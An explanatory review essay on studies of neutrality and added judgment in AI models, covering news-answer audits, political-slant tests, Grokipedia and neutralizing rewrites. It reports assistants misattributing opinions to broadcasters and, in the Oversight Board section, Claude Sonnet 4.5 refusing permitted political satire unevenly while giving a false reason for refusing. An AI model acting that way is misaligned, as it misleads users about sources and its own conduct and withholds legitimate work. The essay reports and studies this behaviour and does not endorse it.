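When people ask an AI assistant about the news, it searches the web for the facts and usually cites its sources, so a reviewer can check whether a judgment in the answer appears in them. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, organized a large check of this kind with the BBC. Their report, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), covers 2,709 answers to 30 common questions, such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated answers in 14 languages from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, without knowing which assistant wrote each one. The answers date from May and June 2025, when free ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on 2.5 Flash.

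Two of the criteria concern evaluation. The first is whether the answer clearly distinguishes opinion from fact. The second is whether it editorializes, which the EBU and BBC define as adding words that imply a point of view or value judgment absent from the cited source. The second criterion applied only to the 2,221 answers that used, or claimed to use, the reviewing broadcaster's own content. The percentages below are calculated from the published counts. A problem is "significant" if it would materially affect the aspect of the answer being judged.

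| Assistant | Opinion and fact: significant problem | Opinion and fact: lesser problem | Editorializing: significant problem | Editorializing: lesser problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 8% | 19% | 4% | 14% |
| Copilot | 6% | 15% | 3% | 10% |
| Gemini | 6% | 18% | 11% | 18% |
| Perplexity | 6% | 18% | 7% | 14% |
| All | 6% | 17% | 6% | 14% |

The headline figure for both criteria is 6%, which excludes lesser problems. When those are included, about a quarter of answers blurred opinion and fact, and a fifth editorialized. The true rate of added judgment could be higher, because judgments attributed to another source or to no one did not count as editorializing.

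In some of the examples, the assistant clearly added its own evaluation. ChatGPT wrote that Trump often used "simplistic, even flawed" methods to set tariffs and cited the Belgian broadcaster RTBF, which had used neither word. In others, the judgment was in the source but the assistant dropped the attribution. Copilot stated as fact that NATO membership offers the best security guarantees in modern history, a view that a Czech politician had expressed in an interview.

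The opinion criterion also covers claims that aren't evaluative. For example, Copilot repeated the White House's explanation of how it had calculated the tariffs as undisputed, although several economists had challenged it. How officials calculated the tariffs is a factual question, even when people disagree about the answer. The 6% figure for opinion and fact therefore includes some contested descriptive claims along with judgments.

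Gemini's high score for editorializing may partly reflect the researchers' questions, which all began by asking the assistant to use a particular broadcaster's sources. Gemini credited the broadcaster or another named source without a supporting link in 54% of its answers, while no other assistant did so in more than 4%. When asked whether Viktor Orbán is a dictator, it listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among his critics, and SVT objected that it had not criticized him. An assistant that names SVT as a source more often has more chances to wrongly attribute an opinion to it, even if its answers contain no more opinion than other assistants' answers.

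The journalists may not all have applied the same standard either. The share of answers rated as having a significant problem distinguishing opinion from fact ranged from 1% to 17% between broadcasters. That range is too wide to be chance, even though each broadcaster rated only about 120 answers. The assistants may have performed worse in some languages, or some newsrooms may have been stricter. Journalists also have an interest in how assistants treat their own employer's work, though project teams reviewed every problem rated significant.

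Selective emphasis came under a separate criterion, whether the answer gave enough context for a non-expert. Significant problems with context affected 14% of all answers and 23% of Copilot's, which were the shortest. One ChatGPT answer reported that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. According to the source, researchers had enough information to study only 29 of the 219, and climate change had intensified 25 of those. The answer makes the effect look rare, although it appeared in most of the events studied. The wording isn't slanted, and a reader could discover the problem only by opening the source.

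The assistants have changed since then. The share of answers with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% to 37% between the BBC's first test, published in February 2025, and its part in this study, but the BBC did not publish a separate trend for editorializing. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that the EBU was still citing the 2025 study in July 2026, when it called for enforceable rules on the accuracy of AI-generated news.

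## How neutral is what models write on contested subjects?

A model asked for an essay on whether Sweden should adopt the euro selects the facts as well as the words. Researchers have no supplied facts to check the essay against, so they have to compare it with something else, such as opposing arguments, the same model's answer to a similar request, or another text on the same subject. The choice of comparison matters because the same model can look balanced by one measure and partisan by another.

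### Essays on Swedish politics

In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) tested six models shortly before Sweden's September 2026 election. They collected 107 propositions, such as "An aviation tax should be introduced", mostly from online questionnaires that match voters with parties. They combined each proposition with 77 writing tasks adapted from real requests to chatbots, including essays, speeches, policy briefs and tweets. For each combination, they requested a text on the proposition, a text on why it was a good idea, and a text on why it was a bad one. That made 24,717 prompts in Swedish for each model, and 148,302 responses in all.

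Gemini 2.5 Flash then labelled each text as only supportive of the proposition, mostly supportive, neutral, mostly opposed, only opposed, or a refusal. "Neutral" covered plain description, unclear texts and a rough balance of arguments, so a text labelled neutral could still contain a lot of evaluation. Bruinsma and colleagues planned to have two people check 540 of the labels but had not finished checking them when they published.

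The table covers the prompts that did not mention a good or bad idea. It counts the propositions on which at least half of a model's texts had the same label.

| Model | Only or mostly supportive | Neutral | No label reached half |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Chat Latest | 7 | 77 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 43 | 37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 31 | 55 |
| Mistral Large | 31 | 22 | 54 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 38 | 11 | 58 |
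| Grok 4.3 | 50 | 9 | 48 |

No model wrote mostly opposing texts on any proposition. The prompts probably explain much of this. The researchers' example of a neutral prompt is "Write an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which asks the model to argue for the euro. A supportive text is therefore weak evidence of a political leaning.

Two propositions about gender are more revealing. To compare models, Bruinsma and colleagues scored each text from +2 (only supportive) to −2 (only opposed), left out refusals, and took the average. On introducing a third legal gender, Grok wrote 11 texts that were only supportive, one that was mostly supportive, 25 neutral ones, 17 that were mostly opposed and 20 that were only opposed. Its score is

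(2 × 11 + 1 − 17 − 2 × 20) / 74 = −0.46

The other five models averaged +0.83. On repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act, Grok scored +1.92 and the others averaged +0.79. The two proposals point in opposite political directions, but the other five models supported both on average, as one would expect if they mostly argue for whatever proposition they receive. Grok opposed the first and strongly supported the second, which looks much more like a political position.

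Grok also differed from the other models on migration and crime. It scored +1.22 on making health and education staff report undocumented migrants, compared with −0.03 for the others, and +1.40 on prison sentences for children, compared with +0.63. Individually, these gaps are less convincing, because Grok wrote one-sidedly in favour of more propositions than any other model. But a general tendency to agree would raise all its scores and leave their order much the same, and Grok's order also differed from that of the other models. Its scores had an average correlation of 0.63 with theirs, while the averages for the other five ranged from 0.77 to 0.82.

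The press release *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (Chalmers University of Technology, 2026) places most of the models near the centre of Swedish politics, which goes a little beyond the evidence. The researchers measured the distance between each model's scores and each party's positions. The Social Democrats were closest to all six models, but no difference between parties was statistically significant. The measure also can't distinguish a model with centrist views from one that takes no side. The questionnaires record a party as agreeing or disagreeing, fully or partly (±2 or ±1), and never as neutral, so a model that scored zero on everything would lie between 1 and 2 points from every party. All the distances in the study are within that range, between 1.45 and 1.92.

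### Answers in 30 words

Schaul (2026) got very different results in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, a test for *The Washington Post*. Schaul asked six models more than two dozen questions about American politics, such as whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources, and limited each answer to 30 words. Schaul then read the answers and recorded whether each contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both.

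The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that GPT-5.5 offered only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43%, Grok 4.3 in 40% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 7%. Arya, which the right-wing social network Gab says it built on conservative principles, did so in 50%. The percentages are consistent with a set of 30 questions, which would mean Claude and Grok differed by only one answer.

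OpenAI's model was the most neutral of the six in the Swedish test and the most one-sided in the *Post*'s. The tests used different versions of it, which may explain some of the difference. But both tests used DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3, and the results for those models also seemed to differ. DeepSeek leaned heavily left in one test and had no distinct party leaning in the other.

The tasks differed in several ways that could matter:

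- Many of the Swedish prompts handed the model a side to argue, whereas Schaul's questions left it to choose one or to cover both.
- The Swedish texts could run to several hundred words, which leaves room for objections. Anthropic complained that Claude normally has more space than Schaul allowed. The limit makes balance harder but not impossible, since Gemini fitted both sides into 93% of its answers.
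- Bruinsma and colleagues scored agreement with a proposition, and Schaul scored left and right. Suppose a model writes one-sided essays for a wealth tax and for lower income tax. Schaul would count one left-leaning text and one right-leaning text. The Swedish method would count two supportive ones.

The country and the language also changed, and nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown. OpenAI and Google both told the *Post* that they could not reproduce its results for their models. But Schaul asked every question five times, and an automatic labeller that matched the hand labels in 98% of cases found the proportions fairly stable.

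The two tests gave the same result for Grok on gender. In Schaul's test, Grok gave mostly left-leaning or mixed answers but took an exclusively right-leaning position on transgender rights. The result is more credible because two such different methods produced it.

As with other stance labels, neither test's scores measure how much evaluation a text contains. An answer with arguments from both sides may consist entirely of judgments. Only Gemini offered an argument for conquering territory, which made its answer balanced by Schaul's standard. The Decoder objects that on some topics the right-leaning position conflicts with the scientific consensus, so a one-sided answer may be accurate.

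### Loaded words in the prompt

Models usually argue the side they are asked to argue. When Bruinsma and colleagues asked models why a proposal was a good idea, 83% to 93% of the texts supported it, depending on the model. When they asked why it was a bad idea, 97% to 99% opposed it. These results reflect instruction-following rather than bias. A loaded question is a harder test of neutrality, because it contains a judgment without asking the model to agree with it.

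In an early study, *Was it “stated” or was it “claimed”?*, Patel and Pavlick (2021) gave language models, including OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, the beginning of a text to continue. Some beginnings contained a marker of the writer's attitude, such as a hedge, an intensifier or the verb "claimed" in place of "said". On average, these markers made the continuation more polarized and steered it towards controversial people and events. GPT-2 was not trained to follow instructions, so we would expect it to match the tone of the text it was given.

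Language that expresses doubt still affects much newer models. *Artificial Intolerance* (2026) examines how stigmatizing language in clinical notes affects models' treatment decisions. Sentences that cast doubt on a patient's symptoms worsened the decisions most, ahead of sentences that blamed or maligned the patient. The decisions got worse as the number of such sentences in a note rose from zero to seven. GLM was affected least, while Qwen and DeepSeek were badly affected.

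OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) applies the same idea to political questions. Its roughly 500 prompts cover 100 topics, with five questions on each, ranging from charged liberal through neutral to charged conservative. The neutral question about the American border asks about its role in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. The charged liberal version starts "Why are we funding racist border militarization", and the charged conservative one starts "Our country is being invaded". A model judge, GPT-5 thinking, scored each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased, after looking for five kinds of bias:

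- dismissing the user's political view, for example by putting the user's words in scare quotes;
- escalating the user's view with charged language;
- stating a political opinion as the model's own;
- covering one side where several legitimate views exist;
- refusing to discuss a political question without a good reason.

OpenAI's models stayed close to objective on neutral and slightly slanted questions and showed moderate bias on charged ones. The bias was mostly stated opinions, one-sided coverage and escalation. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than GPT-4o and o3, whose worst scores were 0.107 and 0.138. The answers OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity also scored above zero.

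Charged liberal questions made the models' answers less neutral than charged conservative ones did. This may reflect a leaning in the models or in the judge, but it could also come from the questions. The liberal question about the border asks why the country pays for a policy, while the conservative one proposes using the military, and OpenAI doesn't say whether it matched such pairs for strength or difficulty.

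OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. This is less reassuring than it sounds because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one in 1,000 responses were political, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that 10% of the political ones were biased. OpenAI is also grading its own models with its own model, so the comparison between charged and neutral questions is more trustworthy than the absolute scores.

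### Grokipedia and Wikipedia

In October 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written entirely by Grok. Musk had accused Wikipedia of left-wing bias, and xAI presented Grokipedia as the more neutral alternative. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared the two encyclopedias' articles on 1,394 politicians from 145 countries who had served in government between 2016 and 2023. Four model judges read every article and rated its bias from −2 (strongly against the politician) to +2 (strongly in favour). In the table, the size of the bias is the average rating with the minus signs removed.

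| Judge | Rated neutral: Grokipedia | Rated neutral: Wikipedia | Size of bias: Grokipedia | Size of bias: Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15% | 35% | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Grok 4 | 66% | 70% | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 79% | 87% | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84% | 90% | 0.20 | 0.13 |

Every judge, including Grok, rated Grokipedia less neutral than Wikipedia. Grok's ratings showed the smallest gap, but with so many articles the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The judges' instructions defined neutrality much as Wikipedia's policy does, which might have favoured Wikipedia. When Vlahos and colleagues removed the definition and repeated the test on 100 pairs, 86% of the ratings did not change.

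They also asked which politicians each encyclopedia favoured, using experts' scores for the politicians' parties on nine scales. In Grokipedia, politicians' ratings were 0.22 points more favourable for each standard deviation their party was further to the economic right, while in Wikipedia the party's economic position made no difference. A party's support for LGBT equality was associated with slightly worse ratings in Grokipedia (−0.10) and slightly better ones in Wikipedia (+0.08). These differences are small on a five-point scale, but they are averages over many politicians.

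Length may account for part of Grokipedia's worse result. Its articles averaged about 6,500 words, and earlier studies had found them considerably longer than Wikipedia's. A longer article has more room for a slanted passage, and Vlahos and colleagues did not adjust for length.

*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) reports a different pattern for American politicians. Grokipedia makes liberals look more left-wing and conservatives more right-wing than Wikipedia does, perhaps because Grok writes about each politician the way that politician's supporters would. However, the program that produced this result can't distinguish taking sides from describing positions. It would rate an article as more conservative if the article listed more of a senator's conservative votes, even if it didn't praise the senator.

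Some of the slant is probably selective emphasis. *What did Elon change?* (2025) finds that Grokipedia's articles on the British prime minister Keir Starmer and the American congresswoman Pramila Jayapal gave alleged controversies more prominence than Wikipedia's did. This finding comes from a reading of two articles in an early version of Grokipedia, chosen because they differed so much from Wikipedia's.

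### How neutral are the judges?

The ratings varied far more between the four judges than between the two encyclopedias. Claude rated 15% of Grokipedia's articles neutral, while DeepSeek rated 84% of the same articles neutral. All four judges gave the same rating to only 24% of the articles. Their ratings were within one step of each other 88% of the time, but "neutral" and "somewhat biased" are one step apart, so judges that close could still disagree about whether an article was biased. Claude also found far more bias in favour of politicians (55% of its ratings) than against them (20%). No human rated the articles, so it's unclear whether Claude is too strict or DeepSeek too lenient. An average across the four judges, such as "39% of Grokipedia's articles are biased", therefore means very little by itself.

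A judge's politics could distort the results more than its strictness. Vlahos and colleagues chose the panel for variety. Earlier studies had placed Claude and DeepSeek left of centre, disagreed about Grok, and described Mistral as centrist by default. Variety helps, but a left-leaning judge might classify praise of a right-wing politician as bias and similar praise of a liberal one as plain description. If all four judges did this to some degree, they could agree with one another and still be wrong about who is favoured.

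Vlahos and colleagues argue that Grok's verdict on its own encyclopedia shows that the slant is in the articles rather than in the judges. Grok did not prefer its own writing, which is good evidence against simple favouritism, but it could still share a leaning with the other judges. Their statistical model can't exclude a shared leaning either, because it lets each judge be more or less generous overall but assumes that all four respond to a politician's ideology in the same way. A more direct test would be to give the judges the same article with only the politician's party changed. The judges also saw no sources, so they could not assess due weight.

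### Which leaders will a model criticize?

A model that writes flyers attacking some leaders but refuses to write them about others is treating those leaders unevenly. This can't be seen in any single flyer, which nobody expects to be neutral anyway. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions and is paid for by a trust that Meta funded, looked for this unevenness in March 2026.

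The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten models by requesting protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of them (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against criticizing the authorities, while the other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States) have no such laws or don't enforce them. All the requests were in English and came from Australia. The study counted a neutral or flattering flyer as a refusal.

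The models refused 14% of the requests about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. The table lists the eight models for which the Board states both rates.

| Model | Refusals: permissive places | Refusals: restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
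| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |

The reasons models gave were often untrue. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to write a flyer about Turkey's president, saying that its rule "applies to any political figure, regardless of country". But it wrote the flyer all five times when the target was Donald Trump or King Charles III, and refused all five times when the target was Xi Jinping.

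The models may have absorbed censorship laws, since some refusals cited Thailand's law against insulting the king, but that wouldn't explain the refusals about Taiwan, which has robust protections for speech. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of the requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places. Perhaps models treat anything close to a dispute with China as sensitive. The odds of a refusal were 8.6 times higher for the restrictive places, but the study covered only ten places, so the size of the effect is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 27).

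The Board also asked models for yes-or-no opinions. Models were less likely to say that there were good reasons to join a protest when the government was restrictive, mostly because of the risk to protesters rather than approval of the government. Of the answers advising against such protests, 57% mentioned risk in their reasoning, compared with 12% for permissive places. The Board found no significant difference between the two groups of places when it asked whether a leader had done a good job, which is a more direct request for a judgment. DeepSeek's models were an exception. DeepSeek-V3.2 favoured the Chinese authorities in all 60 of its opinions about them, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 84% of its own, though it favoured Turkey's authorities in only 2%.

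Testing a model only in English misses any differences between its answers in different languages. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes a separate study, published in *Nature*, in which researchers asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. It answered in English that China is not generally considered one, and in Chinese that this depends on how you define "democracy".

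## Can models remove, add or label evaluation when asked?

People can ask a model to remove judgments from a text that seems slanted, add them to make a text more pointed, or label them without changing the text. Models remove and add evaluation fairly well, although they often change more than they should. They are less reliable at labeling it, and there is limited evidence that they can tell who holds each judgment.

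### GPT-4 as a Wikipedia editor

GPT-4 did poorly when Ashkinaze and colleagues asked it which Wikipedia sentences were slanted. They also gave it Wikipedia's policy and 200 sentences that editors had found slanted, and asked for neutral versions. GPT-4 rewrote each sentence four times, twice directly and twice after first writing a critique of it. For one rewrite of each kind, they told it to change only what was necessary.

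The researchers compared the words GPT-4 removed with the words the editor had removed, ignoring very common words such as "the". Recall is the share of the editor's deletions that GPT-4 also made, and precision is the share of GPT-4's deletions that the editor also made.

| Method | Told to limit changes? | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rewrite | No | 0.77 | 0.37 |
| Direct rewrite | Yes | 0.67 | 0.47 |
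| Critique, then rewrite | No | 0.89 | 0.29 |
| Critique, then rewrite | Yes | 0.82 | 0.36 |

On average, GPT-4 removed 79% of the words that editors removed (recall), but only 37% of its deletions matched theirs (precision). It changed about 14 words per sentence, while editors changed about four. Editors mostly deleted words, but GPT-4 added more than it deleted. In this experiment, anything that raised recall also lowered precision.

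The editor's version was the only standard, and editors miss things, so some of the extra changes were reasonable. But others reintroduced judgment. An editor had removed "noted" from a caption naming the photographer Mathew Brady. After writing a critique, GPT-4 replaced the word with "widely recognized for his contributions to photography", which is longer and just as flattering. It also changed "can treat" to "claims to treat" in the sentence about the herbal clinic, which avoids endorsing the clinic but casts doubt on it.

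Ashkinaze and colleagues then asked 147 Americans to compare the editors' versions with those GPT-4 wrote when told to limit its changes. Participants didn't know which was which. They chose GPT-4's version as more neutral 70% of the time and as more fluent 61%. In a pilot that also let people call the two versions equal, they did so in 21% of answers and still chose GPT-4's version more often than the editors'.

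Participants may have preferred GPT-4's rewrites partly because it also corrected grammar and smoothed clumsy phrasing, and readers may find a well-written sentence more neutral. The participants were also ordinary readers. Wikipedia editors might object to having a whole sentence rewritten to remove "unfortunately". Participants thought that about 40% of GPT-4's rewrites, and about the same share of the editors', removed more information than neutrality required.

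### Why a poor detector can rewrite well

GPT-4 had to decide whether a sentence was slanted in the detection test, but in the rewriting test an editor had already decided that it was, so GPT-4 only had to find the slanted part. It was often good at this even when its verdict in the detection test was wrong. For example, it misjudged the sentence about an advertisement that called Barack Obama a hypocrite, but still identified the one word that expressed a judgment.

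The scoring is also more forgiving, because recall doesn't penalize unnecessary changes. A program that deleted every word would score 1.0. GPT-4 received no neutral sentences to rewrite, so the test couldn't show how often it would change a sentence that needed no correction. The results therefore apply better to an editor who flags individual sentences for rewriting than to one who runs a whole article through the model and relies on it to leave neutral sentences alone.

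Including examples in a prompt helps bring a model's rewriting closer to an editor's. *WETBench* (2025) compares prompts for neutralizing Wikipedia text, some of which include one to five pairs of slanted and corrected passages. With more pairs, the models' wording overlapped substantially more with the editors' reference versions, but measures of shared meaning and neutral style hardly changed. The examples may therefore mainly teach a model how lightly editors edit.

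### Removing other people's judgments

A model can also remove too much because someone tells it to. In *Neutralizing the Narrative*, Kuo, Chu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini rewrite paragraphs of American crime news that the model had rated as biased. Human annotators found the new versions less biased. One of the three prompts covered only the journalist's own language. The other two also told the model to replace loaded quotations with paraphrases that left out the loaded words.

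Suppose an article quotes a former employee who called the dismissals "callous". Under those two prompts, the rewrite might report that the employee was unhappy with the decision. The paragraph would be calmer, but readers would no longer learn what the employee said. Kuo and colleagues chose this approach for readers who are sensitive to biased language from any source. In a news report, removing the quotation would be a mistake, and a lower bias rating would not reflect the lost information.

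Ratings from a program are even weaker evidence. *AutoJourn* (2026) describes a news-writing tool with a button that neutralizes biased sentences. The tool uses programs trained on Wikipedia edits and, in one version, a language model as a fallback. The rewrites lowered the estimated probability of bias by 82% to 92%, as measured by the tool's own detector. Any judgment the detector can't recognize, such as an implied verdict, would remain in the text without affecting the score.

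### Softer words, same verdict

In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst (2026) tested whether rewriting headlines changes how readers respond. They had OpenAI's o3-mini replace emotional words in ten opinion headlines from MSNBC, a left-leaning American news channel. For example, "Trump's new attack on the Civil Rights Act is a license to discriminate" became "Trump's new criticism of the Civil Rights Act is a permission to discriminate". Then 176 conservatives read all ten headlines, each in its original or softened form.

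The softer words made no significant difference to how biased, trustworthy or complete readers found the headlines, or to how open they were to the writer's view. Perceived bias fell by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale, which could easily be chance. But when 100 other conservatives saw both versions side by side, they rated the softened ones slightly less biased (59.4 out of 100, compared with 63.1). People can notice a change in wording when they compare two texts, even if it wouldn't affect them if they read only one. Ashkinaze and colleagues' participants also compared versions side by side, so their preference for GPT-4's rewrites may be weak evidence of how people would respond to a rewritten article on its own.

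The instructions explain much of the result, because they required o3-mini to keep the writer's viewpoint and any negative judgments. The phrase "a permission to discriminate" still condemns the policy. The experiment therefore shows the limits of changing loaded words while leaving an explicit verdict in place.

In a second experiment, Feroz and Kunst let o3-mini rephrase whole sentences. As an example, they gave it "None of us are safe from a lawless White House" changed to "Concerns grow over unlawful actions by the current White House". Conservatives found the rephrased headlines more trustworthy and complete and were more willing to engage with them, and liberals didn't think less of them. But the researchers also told the model to use "a conservative communication style", so readers may have been responding to a style they liked rather than to neutrality. The example also isn't fully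 neutral, because it doesn't say whose concerns these are and still states as fact that the actions were unlawful.

### Asking for a neutral answer

A user can ask for a neutral text from the start instead of repairing a slanted one. Political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall tested this in 2025 with 24 models from eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and xAI. The models answered 30 political questions, such as whether the United States should abolish the death penalty. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans compared the answers head-to-head, making 180,126 evaluations. Both Democrats and Republicans thought nearly all the models leaned towards the Democrats.

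The researchers then added a simple instruction to be neutral. People perceived significantly less slant, with the greatest improvement among Republicans, and reported being more satisfied with the answers. Harrison (2025) gives examples in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*. Without the instruction, one of Alibaba's models argued that abolishing the death penalty "promotes fairness". A neutral answer from a Google model gave strong arguments for both sides and noted that the states remain divided. Neutral answers were more likely to contain words such as "complex", "balance" and "careful".

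The Google model's answer, like other balanced answers, may still be full of moral claims. To make it neutral in the narrower sense, the model would have to attribute each claim to the people who make it. Using words like "complex" leaves the existing judgments in place and adds the claim that the question is hard, which some people on each side would reject.

Hall reported in a later essay, *AI's Political Architecture*, that Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave the highest quality marks to answers rated as unslanted. That suggests readers don't simply want to hear their own views, although people may also be more likely to call an answer unslanted if they like it. Harrison reports that Hall also warns that an answer can seem neutral to users and be factually wrong.

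### Adding a frame on request

Models can add evaluation too. The summaries in Giannouris and colleagues' study became more favourable to an institution when the prompt gave the model that goal, even though they kept nearly all the facts. Asghari and Nenno (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Socio-Political Frames in Language Models*, asked five models for short texts that evoke a named frame, such as "us vs. them", without explaining the frame. Some prompts asked for an original story, others for a Bible passage or a science fiction plot. Two annotators judged whether each text evoked the right frame and agreed 88% of the time. The table shows how often the models succeeded.

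| Model | Original stories | Bible passages | Science fiction | All texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| Mistral 7B | 95% | 75% | 65% | 78% |
| Llama 2 7B | 90% | 70% | 55% | 72% |
| Yi 6B | 80% | 35% | 80% | 65% |
| Vicuna 7B | 80% | 45% | 40% | 55% |

Vicuna's overall score of 55% understates its skill at framing. It succeeded with 80% of its original stories and failed mostly when it had to find a suitable existing text. Eight of its 27 failures were refusals, blanks or garbled answers. All five models are now old, and even the small ones could usually write with a given framing when they were free to invent the facts.

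That freedom limits what the scores show about adding evaluation to a factual report. About a third of the successful passages from the Bible or science fiction contained invented details, so a model can use the right frame and still get facts wrong.

A text can also evoke a frame without endorsing it. Two of the frames come from the linguist George Lakoff, who argued that people's political views draw on two ideals of the family, a "strict father" who enforces discipline and a "nurturing parent". In Llama 2's strict-father story, a man growls at a daughter who is late for dinner, and she cowers in tears. Mistral produced a proverb that presents discipline as a form of love. Asghari and Nenno give both as examples of the strict-father frame, though the story makes the father look frightening and the proverb makes him look caring.

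### Where a model represents a frame

Asghari and Nenno also looked inside Llama 3 8B. The model processes text in 32 layers, and each layer represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a list of 4,096 numbers. To find which of these numbers carry information about the frame, the researchers used a method called causal tracing:

1. Give the model a sentence to complete, saying that in the "strict father" frame, misbehaviour is met with something. The model answers "punishment". With "nurturing parent" it answers "empathy".
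2. Replace the numbers for the frame's name with random noise, which makes the model's answer incomprehensible.
3. Restore the original numbers for one token in one layer, and check whether the right answer returns.
4. Repeat this for every token and layer.

The answer returned at the end of the frame's name in the early layers and at the last word of the prompt from about the middle layers onwards. The model apparently computes the name's meaning and then passes that information to the point where it writes the next word.

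Asghari and Nenno next trained a simple classifier on the numbers from layer 17 to separate strict-father or nurturing-parent texts from others. With five of the 4,096 numbers, it reached F1 scores of 0.94 and 0.88 on new texts, and with only one, it reached 0.81 and 0.88. But there were only about 39 texts of each kind and roughly 16 in each test, so one or two different answers would have changed the scores noticeably. Every strict-father text also contained the word "father", and the researchers acknowledge that the classifier may have picked up familiar words rather than a moral outlook.

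### Prompting compared with steering

If a model represents a quality such as enthusiasm in a consistent way, a researcher might control that quality directly instead of asking for it. This is called activation steering. In one version, the researcher takes answers that have the quality and answers that lack it, and averages the model's internal numbers for each group. Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction, *v*. As the model writes, the researcher adds a multiple of it to the model's internal numbers *h*:

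*h*′ = *h* + *α*·*v*

A larger *α* pushes harder. Pryzant and colleagues' rewriting system used a similar addition to mark the words it should change.

In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared steering with ordinary instructions on Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They set targets at three levels of detail. For sentiment, the broad target might be to sound enthusiastic, the middle one to use celebratory emphasis, and the exact one to include the word "hooray". GPT-4.1 mini gave each answer three scores from 0 to 4, for hitting the target, following the user's instructions and reading fluently. The table shows the harmonic mean of these scores for sentiment, which is low if any one of them is low, averaged across the three models.

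| Method | Broad target | Manner of expression | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 1.32 | 1.15 | 0.00 |
| Instruction | 3.15 | 3.17 | 2.79 |
| Instruction with three examples | 3.39 | 3.33 | 2.93 |
| Steering, difference of averages | 2.69 | 2.56 | 0.03 |
| Steering, trained direction | 2.92 | 2.57 | 1.18 |

Steering worked almost as well as instructions for the broad target but mostly failed to produce exact wording. Stronger steering didn't solve the problem, because past a certain strength the models followed the user's request less well and wrote less fluently. Steering also requires access to a model's internal numbers, which people using a commercial chatbot don't have.

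Xu and colleagues tested sentiment, personality and language features, not moral evaluation, and a model can sound enthusiastic without judging anyone's conduct. Still, the results favour instructions over steering for neutral editing, because changing "axed" to "dismissed" while leaving "20 December" alone requires control over individual words, where steering was weakest.

### Marking judgments without removing them

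Labels let readers decide what to do about a loaded word. In *UnBias-Plus*, Radwan, ElKady and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two open models to label biased passages. For each passage, the models give its position, the type and severity of the bias, an explanation and a suggested replacement. The researchers tested the models on 350 news sentences from the BABE dataset, half of them biased.

| Model | Biased words found | Average score for recognizing unbiased text (out of 5) | Median score |
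|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 85% | 3.44 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71% | 4.16 | 5 |

The smaller model found more of the words annotators had marked, but it was much worse at recognizing text with nothing to mark. It probably found more partly because it flagged more, the same trade-off GPT-4 showed in rewriting. The published scores don't include precision for individual words, so they don't show how many of the flagged words were correct. GPT-4o mini assigned the scores for unbiased text, which may also have added errors. The newer models tested in BAIT also had trouble locating the right passages.

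A useful label would also state whose judgment a passage expresses. There is little evidence on how well models identify this, and most of it is indirect. GPT-4 treated the advertisement's "hypocrite" as the writer's own word, and GPT-5 made the same kind of mistake with opinions quoted in Estonian texts. These errors don't establish how often current models are right when explicitly asked who holds each judgment.

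There is also little direct evidence on whether models can audit their own drafts. In the closest test, GPT-4 critiqued Wikipedia sentences before revising them, but people had written those sentences. Writing the critique helped it catch more of what editors removed, but also led it to make more unnecessary changes.

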